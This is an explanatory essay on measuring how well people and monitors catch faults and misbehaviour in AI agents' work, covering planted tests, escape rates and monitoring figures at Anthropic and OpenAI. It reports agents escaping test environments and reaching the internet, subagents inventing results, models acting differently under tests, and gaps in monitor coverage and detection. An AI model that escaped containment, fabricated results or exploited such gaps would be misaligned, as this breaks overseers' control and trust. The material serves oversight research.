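*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload, 50 with cancers and 50 without. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in ordinary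 work. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, so the comparison isn't perfect. Evans and her colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), as one would expect if people grow reluctant to report rare things, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

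If code reviewers behaved like these radiologists, those who catch 70% of faults in daily work would catch 88% in a test where half of the pull requests had faults. The real difference could be larger or smaller, since following a program's logic is different from scanning an image. Research on human oversight of AI doesn't establish the size of the difference either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies in the field use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The frequency of faults should mainly affect human reviewers, because a monitor that processes each transcript separately isn't influenced by how many clean ones came before.

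### Planting faults in everyday work

Many airports already run planted tests during normal work, using X-ray machines that add pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real bags. The security officer finds out straight away whether they spotted the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this exposes officers to threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those officers can't return to screening until they pass a test.

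At one airport, officers caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. That share was 65% when the machine had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had added the threat to a bag. Officers who can spot a fake may learn to look for fakes instead of weapons. Code reviewers could likewise learn to look for signs that code was planted instead of for misbehaviour if, for example, all the planted code came from the same unfamiliar account.

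Planting cases can also change the behaviour that a company is trying to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained a T and were followed by feedback. In a second experiment with two different target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra trials had shown it. Reviewers at a company that plants a backdoor every week might therefore get better at finding backdoors but not at finding manipulated results. The company's measured detection rate for backdoors would be accurate, but the testing itself would have raised it.

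A high overall detection rate can hide poor detection of rare faults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Varying the planted faults helps, but a company can only plant faults that someone has thought of.

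Planted cases may be more useful for measuring review than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into breast screening did no better than having a second person read the scans. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in later work to help people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

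The best way to measure oversight is probably to add planted cases slowly, as Evans and her colleagues did with old mammograms. They gave the mammograms fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. A company would similarly have to make sure that a planted change never merged, even if a reviewer approved it. The main drawback is that the test takes a long time. With one planted fault in every 100 changes, a test of 60 faults takes 6,000 changes. The invented team that produces 96 significant changes a day would need about three months of working days to finish it, and by then it might be using a different AI model.

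## How often faults in AI-produced work pass human review

A company can also assess its reviewers using faults that its agents produced without being told to. Some of these faults get past review and cause trouble later, and staff can go back through the work and count them. Chan and colleagues call this an oversight effectiveness retrospective. It covers review under normal working conditions, which a test with planted faults can only imitate, and it counts honest mistakes as well as any sabotage. The method is difficult because staff don't start with a list of the faults.

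### How a retrospective works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Staff draw a random sample of AI-produced outputs. These can be pull requests, analyses of experimental data, or logs of how an agent watched over a training run. The sample has to be random because people mostly remember the outputs that went wrong.
2. For each output, staff record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, and how much an AI system helped.
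3. They record each fault that anyone has found in the output, how severe it was, and whether it came to light during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use.
4. They report the share of outputs with faults and the time until discovery, broken down by severity.

The third step requires some investigation because a bug report rarely names the change that caused the bug. For code, a common method called SZZ starts from the later fix and traces the bug to whichever change last modified the lines that the fix deleted or altered. In the invented case of the skipped files, when somebody rewrote the check for damaged files, the history of those lines would lead back to the agent's pull request. If a colleague had tidied up those lines in the meantime, SZZ would wrongly trace the bug to the colleague's change. It also fails when a fix only adds lines, because there are no old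 lines to trace.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used SZZ to build a test for AI code reviewers from the history of open-source projects. They had an AI model check 1,168 of the most promising traces to see whether the blamed change had introduced the bug, and it rejected 432 (37%). If those rejections were correct, a company that skipped this check would blame the wrong change for more than a third of its faults.

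Chan and colleagues expect this measure to take more effort than the others they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. They also consider the results fairly sensitive, because a high fault rate could embarrass the company that publishes it.

### The escape rate and its denominators

The escape rate is the share of faulty outputs, or of faults, that pass review unnoticed. These two versions differ slightly, but both are very different from a third figure that people can easily mistake for them.

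Suppose staff sample 1,000 pull requests that the company merged. Reviewers found 60 faults in 50 of them, and the authors fixed these before the merge. Over the next six months, people found another 30 faults in 25 of the pull requests. Reviewers had also caught faults in five of those 25, so 70 pull requests had at least one known fault.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escape rate, counting faults | 30 of 90 known faults | 33% |
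| Escape rate, counting outputs | 25 of 70 faulty pull requests | 36% |
| Share of merged work with an escaped fault | 25 of 1,000 pull requests | 2.5% |
| Share of outputs with any fault, caught or not | 70 of 1,000 pull requests | 7% |

Both figures are accurate, but the 36% escape rate is the better measure of review. The 2.5% measures how much faulty code the company is running, which depends on the agents as well as the reviewers. If a new model made half as many faults, the 2.5% would fall to about 1.25% even if the reviewers were no better at catching them. Chan and colleagues ask companies to report the share of outputs with defects, but the records they propose include when each defect was found, so a company could also calculate the escape rate.

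The breakdown by severity matters here too, because an escape rate of 33% would sound much worse than it was if 28 of the 30 escaped faults were misspelt graph labels.

Staff also have to decide how to count a fault that a reviewer notices but lets through. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave AI reviewers patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and its reviews of 16 of them described the defect. The model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task. These 16 aren't strictly escapes, because the reviewer noticed the faults, but the code is just as faulty. Counting them separately is useful because a reviewer who misses a fault may need more time or knowledge, while one who describes it and still approves the change probably needs clearer requirements.

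### Estimating the faults nobody has found

All of these figures leave out faults that nobody has found yet. Two people who review the same work separately can give a rough idea of how many there are.

Suppose Ana finds 20 faults and Ben finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, which is half. If he finds half of all faults, his 15 are half of the total, and the total is 30:

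20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, Ana and Ben found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so an estimated 5 of the 30, or about 17%, got past them both. By the same estimate, Ana missed 10 of the 30, or 33%, and Ben missed 15, or half. If most of the company's pull requests have only one reviewer, the share of faults that usually get past review is closer to these individual rates than to 17%.

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, release them and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced the method in 1992 to software inspection, in which people read code or documents to look for faults.

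The simple formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose a piece of work has 40 faults and two reviewers check it. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any one of the 20 obvious faults and a 10% chance of catching any one of the 20 subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 20 faults, and 16.4 are on both lists. The formula estimates the total at 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed about 3% of the faults, when they had missed 41%. Their lists overlap so much because both reviewers found mostly the obvious faults, and a large overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many faults were missed.

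The estimate can also be too high. If Ana concentrates on the data-loading code and Ben on the training code, their lists will barely overlap, however careful they are. The overlap will also look smaller than it is if staff don't realise that two differently worded comments describe the same fault.

Tests on software inspections suggest that underestimates are the more common problem. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attributed underestimates to unmet assumptions, and found that a correction based partly on past experience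 could improve the results.

The method did better in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999), which simulated pairs of inspectors in 48 scenarios, varying the inspectors' skill and how hard the faults were to find. Chapman's version of the method performed best. It corrects a bias in small samples by adding 1 to each count and subtracting 1 at the end, which for Ana and Ben gives 21 × 16 / 11 − 1, or about 29.5 faults. It also led to better decisions about whether to inspect the work again than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

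These results are compatible, because an estimate can be inaccurate as a count but still good enough to show that a second look is worthwhile. A company could sensibly use two reviewers to decide whether an important change needs more review. If it publishes the estimate as an escape rate, it should say that the true rate is probably higher.

AI reviewers are a cheap way to get to four inspectors, but copies of a model tend to miss the same things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions with one planted bug each. On one function, all five runs of the AI review flagged something else and declared the code correct. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. The experiments used only five functions each, and Claude proposed their design. Still, five identical reviews would badly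 mislead the formula, because it treats perfect agreement as evidence that no faults remain to be found.

Human and AI reviewers may tend to miss the same faults. The best AI reviewer that Yang and colleagues tested caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. The bugs that human reviewers had missed were apparently harder for the AI reviewer too. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers collected the first group from review comments and the second from later fixes.

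### What reviewers catch and miss

People have long estimated how many faults reviewers miss in code written by other people. A literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite found that inspections catch an average of 57% of defects in code and design documents and miss the other 43%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in commits (saved changes to the code) that reviewers had approved. The two findings can't be compared directly, because the 57% is a share of defects and the 54% is a share of reviews.

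Recent studies have mostly tested AI reviewers or looked at what happens after a merge, so they give only indirect evidence of how many faults human reviewers catch in AI-written code.

The largest of these tests, by Yang and colleagues, has 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Each task contains a bug that a person had confirmed, and an AI reviewer succeeds if it identifies the bug in one of its five most important comments. On the open-source tasks, the best score rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on the private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. An AI company's research code is also private, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to how AI reviewers would perform on it. Some AI reviewers failed because they relied on a misleading description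 of the change, much like the colleague in the skipped-files case.

In its own retrospective, Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website before they went live. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but the automated reviewer would also have missed about two thirds of them.

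It's less clear that AI reviews help human reviewers find the most serious faults. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews had shifted the developers' attention. This is a good reason to record AI assistance in a retrospective, since a company that counted only the faults caught could mistake a rise in minor findings for better oversight.

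*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs that faults in AI-written code had escaped review at one company. It measured how often an author followed a merged pull request with a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often when the original pull request had an AI label. But authors were also 4.8 points more likely to follow these pull requests with a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. After adjusting for this, the study estimated that bug fixes were 0.3 points more frequent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

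The result is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't measure how often faults pass review. The researchers didn't know which files each change had touched, so some fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier pull request. They also looked only one or two weeks ahead, and some faults take longer to appear.

### Faults that surface late

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug caused it to keep clearing reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by the company's staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, fifteen days after the release, so a retrospective that counted only bugs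 fixed within two weeks would have missed it. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an AI system wrote the change.

Anthropic investigated after users complained, and at first it couldn't reproduce the problems through its own use and evaluations. Much research code has no outside users to complain. A program that filters training data can discard the wrong files for months, and the only sign may be a model that is slightly worse than it should be. Many escaped faults are never found, so escape rates for research code are likely to be underestimates.

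Late discovery also distorts comparisons over time. If a company compares its January and August changes at the end of September, people have had eight months to find faults in the January changes but only one month for the August ones. Agents may seem to have improved when people haven't yet found their latest mistakes. The company can avoid this by counting only faults found within a fixed period after each change, such as 90 days, and only in changes at least that old. The average time to discovery will still be too short because it excludes faults nobody has found.

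Staff could also draw a random sample of approved changes and have two experienced people review each one thoroughly and separately. This gives an answer within days, without waiting for faults to appear, and the overlap in the faults they find gives a rough minimum for the number both missed. The reviews take a lot of time, so the sample would be small.

### Why reviewed work can look worse

Breaking results down by level of review can give a misleading picture of whether review works. Companies usually give the most review to the riskiest changes, which can make review look harmful even when it helps.

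Suppose 20% of risky changes start with a fault and careful review catches 70% of those faults, leaving 6% of risky changes faulty. Suppose also that 2% of routine changes start with a fault and a quick review catches none of them. After review, the risky changes have three times the fault rate of the routine ones, even though careful review caught most of their faults.

Comparing changes of similar risk helps if staff rated the risk before they knew the outcome. A stronger method is to choose some routine changes at random and review them carefully. Any difference between these and the other routine changes then reflects the review. This experiment doesn't require reducing the checks on risky work.

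The comparison also depends on staff knowing what each review involved. Chan and colleagues note that companies may define human review differently, with some counting a quick glance and others only a detailed audit. Definitions can also vary within a company. If half of its "full reviews" are really glances, full review will seem much less effective than it is. Staff therefore need to record what the reviewer did, such as whether they ran the code.

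Authorship is also hard to determine, because most outputs are partly human-written and partly AI-written, and a fault can come from the way the parts fit together. An agent might write a correct function that fails because a person's older code passes it dates in an unexpected format. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies may have to build systems to track which portions AI wrote, and mention a labelling standard proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor. Where AI writes more than 80% of the merged code, as at Anthropic, it may be simpler to sample from all of the code and worry less about who wrote each line.

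Tests and review habits developed around human mistakes, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may catch those mistakes more reliably than an AI system's. If so, comparisons with human work will understate the faults in AI-written work, which is a further problem that labels can't fix.

### When the output is a conclusion

People can usually agree that code is faulty once they have seen it fail, but a research conclusion can be wrong even if all the code behind it works.

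Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied this kind of output with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a conference paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

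The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments and to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on changing data, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work after the few it tried had failed.

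The faults were in what these agents chose to test and what they concluded from the tests. A code reviewer might have approved everything the agents wrote, and a retrospective limited to pull requests wouldn't have recorded the faults. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a better story.

An escape rate for work like this would also be hard to calculate, because reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. The two-reviewer estimate depends on matching the faults on two lists, so it means little if one reviewer lists as a fault something the other considers a reasonable choice.

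The agents' own AI review system never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed them alongside numerous minor points, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, the researchers couldn't tell whether the agents' system could distinguish bad work from good or would have rejected anything.

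AI reviewers may sometimes check material that human reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code in which an AI reviewer reported a problem. The problem, if real, meant that the paper's core data were wrong.

Checking a conclusion properly takes a lot of time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own summary of the shadow evaluations, reports that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. The logs showed five cases in which a subagent (an agent working for the main one) had invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught all five before the final draft. Anyone who read only the finished papers would not have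 known about these faults or the check that removed them.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a rate. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one system, but the repeat doesn't show how newer models would perform.

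The study measured whether agents could do good research, so it doesn't show how often bad research gets past a company's reviewers. To find out, a company could adapt the method by giving agents questions that its own researchers had already answered but not published, then sending the results to the usual reviewers without telling them. The researchers who knew the answers would then identify any unsound conclusions the reviewers had accepted. At 20 hours of expert time per project, a sample of 60 projects would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks for one person.

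## What monitoring figures show and what they leave out

Planted tests and retrospectives take weeks of staff time, but a company that monitors its agents can get another set of numbers with little extra work, because the monitors already record what they read and flag. In September 2026, alongside its automation index, Anthropic proposed that AI companies publish three such numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists them as coverage, latency and escalation rate. Coverage is the share of agent activity that monitors read. Latency is the time between an action and its review. Escalation rate is how much activity the monitors flag or pass on to people.

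Anthropic presents these three figures as measures of its ability to oversee its agents and intervene in their actions. The figures are better at showing how much work the monitors do than how well they do it. All three would have looked excellent in the hypothetical case of the skipped files.

### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. They made more than a billion decisions that month, an average of one per agent every 80 seconds. An online monitor checks each action before it takes effect. Soni also reports, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which is roughly 21,000 in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

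A separate offline system reads transcripts after the agents have acted. It can look for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a check on one action at a time could easily miss. The cases it flags go to further automated review, and only the highest-priority ones reach people.

| Stage | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked before they take effect | over 1 billion in August | 100% on this platform |
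| Decisions blocked | about 21,000 in August | one in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards for more automated review | about 100,000 a week | one to two per 1,000, according to Infobae |
| Cases passed to people | about 50 a week | one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts |

If Infobae's rate is a share of transcripts, the offline system reads between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. But the platform's agents made only about 225 million decisions a week, so each transcript would contain two to five decisions, which is very short for a record of an agent's work. Perhaps a "transcript" is a fragment of a session, or perhaps the offline system also reads activity from other platforms. Anyone comparing two companies' flag rates would need to know what each counts as a transcript, because a company can roughly halve its rate by splitting the same sessions into twice as many transcripts.

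### What counts as covered

OpenAI's coverage figure is almost as high as Anthropic's. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using one of its most capable reasoning models. At Anthropic's volume, the remaining 0.1% would be a million unmonitored decisions a month. It would matter a lot whether those were scattered at random or all came from one team's unusual setup.

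A larger problem is that the percentage leaves out some activity altogether. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the incident began in internal evaluations where OpenAI wasn't running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The 99.9% figure could have been accurate at the time, because it described coding traffic, not evaluations.

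OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported in October that the monitoring covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, it also covered every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). For some less capable models, it covered most workloads. By November, OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

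These descriptions are more useful than a single percentage because they list kinds of activity, so a reader can ask what is missing. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that companies report the fraction of model output they monitor for each type of deployment. Anthropic's 100% would be the figure for only one type of deployment.

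Full coverage also doesn't mean that the monitor would detect a problem. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators separately test the claims that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. A coverage figure is relevant only to the first claim.

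### Review time and detection time

The latency figures for the two companies aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's online monitor usually checks an action within seconds and before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's review of coding agents comes about 30 minutes later, once the session is over. By then a colleague may already have approved or merged the agent's pull request, and the warning can only prompt someone to undo it.

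OpenAI's newer arrangement is harder to summarize in one number. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company now checks Codex traffic at the end of each turn (the stretch of work before the agent hands back to the user) and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. If a turn lasts three hours, the check at the end could come nearly three hours after a harmful action, so OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. At the average pace of Anthropic's agents, an agent would make about 22 decisions in 30 minutes.

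All of these figures measure how soon a monitor reads an action. This is the same as the time to detection only if the monitor recognises the problem when it reads the action. In September, a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Detection can take much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. The company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and only in August did it find an incident that had happened in January.

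GovAI recommends reporting the lag between an attack and its detection, which would capture this difference. The choice of average also matters. If a company detects nine problems after 15 minutes each and a tenth after seven months, the median is still 15 minutes but the mean is about three weeks. Until the company finds the tenth, the median and mean are both 15 minutes. Reporting the longest delay alongside the median would make the figures hard to misread.

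### From blocks to bad actions

Anthropic's 21,000 blocks could reflect a lot of misbehaviour or very little. Telling which requires knowing the monitor's precision and its detection rate. Precision is the share of blocks that stopped an action the agent's overseers would reject. The detection rate is the share of the agent's attempts at such actions that the monitor blocked.

Blocks multiplied by precision gives the number of bad actions the monitor stopped. The total number of bad actions multiplied by the detection rate gives the same number. Therefore:

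bad actions = blocks × precision / detection rate

Suppose 10% of the 21,000 blocks were correct, so the monitor stopped 2,100 bad actions. If it caught 80% of bad actions, the agents attempted about 2,600 and about 500 got through. If it caught 20%, they attempted 10,500 and 8,400 got through. Anthropic would publish the same figure, one in 47,000, in both cases.

Changing the precision as well makes the range much wider. These percentages are invented, but each combination is consistent with 21,000 blocks:

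| Share of blocks that are correct | Bad actions if the monitor detects 80% | Bad actions if it detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 260 | 1,050 |
| 10% | about 2,600 | 10,500 |
| 50% | about 13,100 | 52,500 |

The largest estimate is 200 times the smallest. But even 52,500 bad actions would be only one in 19,000 decisions, so the whole range is consistent with Anthropic's statement, reported by Infobae, that individual agents rarely misbehave. Anthropic adds that the consequences of a decision could grow as automation increases. If a single action can ruin a training run, the number of bad actions that get through matters more than their share of a billion decisions.

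A monitor can work well even with a precision of 10%. In the 10% example, the monitor wrongly blocked 18,900 harmless decisions out of roughly a billion, or about one in 53,000. Most of its blocks were mistakes only because harmless decisions vastly outnumbered bad ones. If a company tried to raise precision by blocking only the most blatant cases, it might lower the detection rate. Its published block rate would also fall, which could look like an improvement.

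The formula also counts actions rather than incidents, so an agent that tries the same forbidden command five times may add five blocks to the total. A new agent that works in smaller steps will make more decisions for the same task, which lowers the block rate even if it misbehaves just as often per task.

### Comparing block rates over time

A company might hope to avoid the problem by watching for changes. Suppose its block rate falls by half, from one in 47,000 to one in 94,000, while the number of decisions stays the same. At least three different things could have happened:

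- The agents attempted half as many bad actions.
- The agents behaved as before, but the monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to 40% and it made half as many false alarms.
- Engineers improved the monitor so that it still stopped the same 2,100 bad actions but made far fewer false alarms, raising its precision from 10% to 20%.

The first and third are good news and the second is bad. Comparisons are more reliable when the monitor and the type of work stay the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags from one step of a training run to the next to detect new behaviour and relapses into old behaviour. If nothing else changed during the run, a sudden jump in flags is reasonable evidence that the model has changed, even if nobody knows the monitor's precision.

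OpenAI also gives a reason to keep counting real cases instead of relying on behavioural tests. It found that models that often reason about what a test is designed to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But the tests could have overstated how often models misbehave in real use.

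### Measuring precision and the detection rate

Precision is the easier of the two to measure because the company has a complete list of blocks. Staff could draw 400 at random and judge each one. If 40 were correct, precision would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 13%. Assuming a detection rate of 80%, the number of bad actions would be between about 1,900 and 3,500, a range narrow enough to be useful. To read 400 blocks in a month, staff would have to read about 90 a week, more than the 50 cases people at Anthropic now receive.

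The detection rate is harder to measure, so evaluators usually substitute the detection rate for planted misbehaviour. If a monitor catches 80% of planted cases but only 20% of real ones, an estimate based on the planted rate will be a quarter of the true number of bad actions.

Detection rates for other systems don't help much. Anthropic reports that auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it happens. Using that rate in the formula with the 21,000 internal blocks would give a falsely precise answer, because the rate comes from a different system and covers only one kind of behaviour. GovAI also describes a comparison at OpenAI, whose monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is a 100% detection rate on the cases people noticed, which may be only the obvious ones.

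A detection rate may also apply to only one stage of monitoring. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its offline monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how often those transcripts go on to reach a person. Later filters can discard them. Suppose the first monitor flags 90% of planted cases, automated review passes on half of those, and people recognise 80% of what they read:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

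If 90% of planted cases reach human review and reviewers escalate 40% of those, the whole process catches 36% of the cases, though a report on the first stage alone would give 90%. GovAI asks companies to publish both rates.

### What fifty cases a week can establish

People at Anthropic see about 50 cases a week, or 2,600 a year. Reading them can confirm that a serious incident happened and reveal unexpected kinds of misbehaviour. It also shows whether the cases at the top of the list belong there. With so few cases, a reviewer could spend hours on each, which would be impossible for 100,000 transcripts.

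But the 50 can't show how common misbehaviour is, because they aren't a random sample. If 40 of them are real problems, that doesn't mean 80% of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain problems. The cut-off may be too strict in that case, since the transcripts ranked just below the fiftieth are probably similar and nobody has read them. If only one of the 50 is a real problem, there may be few problems in the whole list, or the automated ranking may be putting the wrong cases first.

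The meaning of the number 50 also depends on how cases reach human reviewers. If every case above a fixed level of seriousness goes to a person, the number will rise when agents misbehave more. If reviewers take the top 50, the number reflects how much time they have, and it will stay at 50 even if serious misbehaviour doubles. Help Net Security reports roughly 30 summaries a week at Anthropic. If the two figures count the same thing, the change from 30 to 50 could mean more serious misbehaviour, a lower threshold or more reviewers.

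The human reviews would be much more informative if people also read 50 transcripts each week, chosen at random from the flagged ones that automated review had set aside. If five of those contained a problem that a person should have seen, an estimated 10% of all the transcripts set aside would contain one, or about 10,000 a week, with an interval from about 4,000 to 21,000. If none did, the share could still be as high as 6%, or 6,000 a week, but four weeks in a row with none would lower that limit to about 1,500 a week.

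### Sampling work that nobody flagged

Random sampling can also estimate what the first monitor missed, but when misbehaviour is very rare, a useful sample has to be far larger than people can read on their own. Suppose they read 50 unflagged transcripts every week for a year and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to about 0.12% of the unflagged transcripts could still be bad, which would be nearly 58,000 out of 50 million transcripts a week.

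OpenAI deals with this by having other AI systems check the sample. Its monitoring has four layers. The first uses activation probes, which are small programs that use little computing power to check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If a probe flags something, an AI reviewer in the second layer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. In the third, an AI investigator can reconstruct the whole case. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of what the probes didn't flag.

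That 5% makes it possible to estimate how many bad cases the probes missed. Suppose the reviewer correctly identifies eight bad cases in one week's sample and normally catches 80% of those it reads. The sample then probably contained 10, and since it was a twentieth of the unflagged activity, the probes missed about 200. If the reviewer found none, the probes probably missed no more than 75. A sample that people could read in a week would be too small to support a limit that low.

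The estimate has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the reviewer's own detection rate. If the probes and the reviewer tend to miss the same things, the reviewer will find fewer problems in the sample than it contains. Having people check some of the sample closely would help. Second, internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. OpenAI does this because the probes are so sensitive, and reviewing everything is stronger than reviewing a 5% sample. But the 5% sample doesn't measure what the reviewer misses in coding work, which is where much of AI research automation happens. Estimating that would require sending a separate random sample of what the reviewer passed to the investigator or a person.

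### When a new model is harder to monitor

A detection rate can become outdated when a company starts using a different agent. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It helps a monitor because it can show why the model took an action, and the same action can be innocent or not depending on the reason. For example, OpenAI says that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

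The problem affects more than one model. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, it also tracks the properties that make them possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

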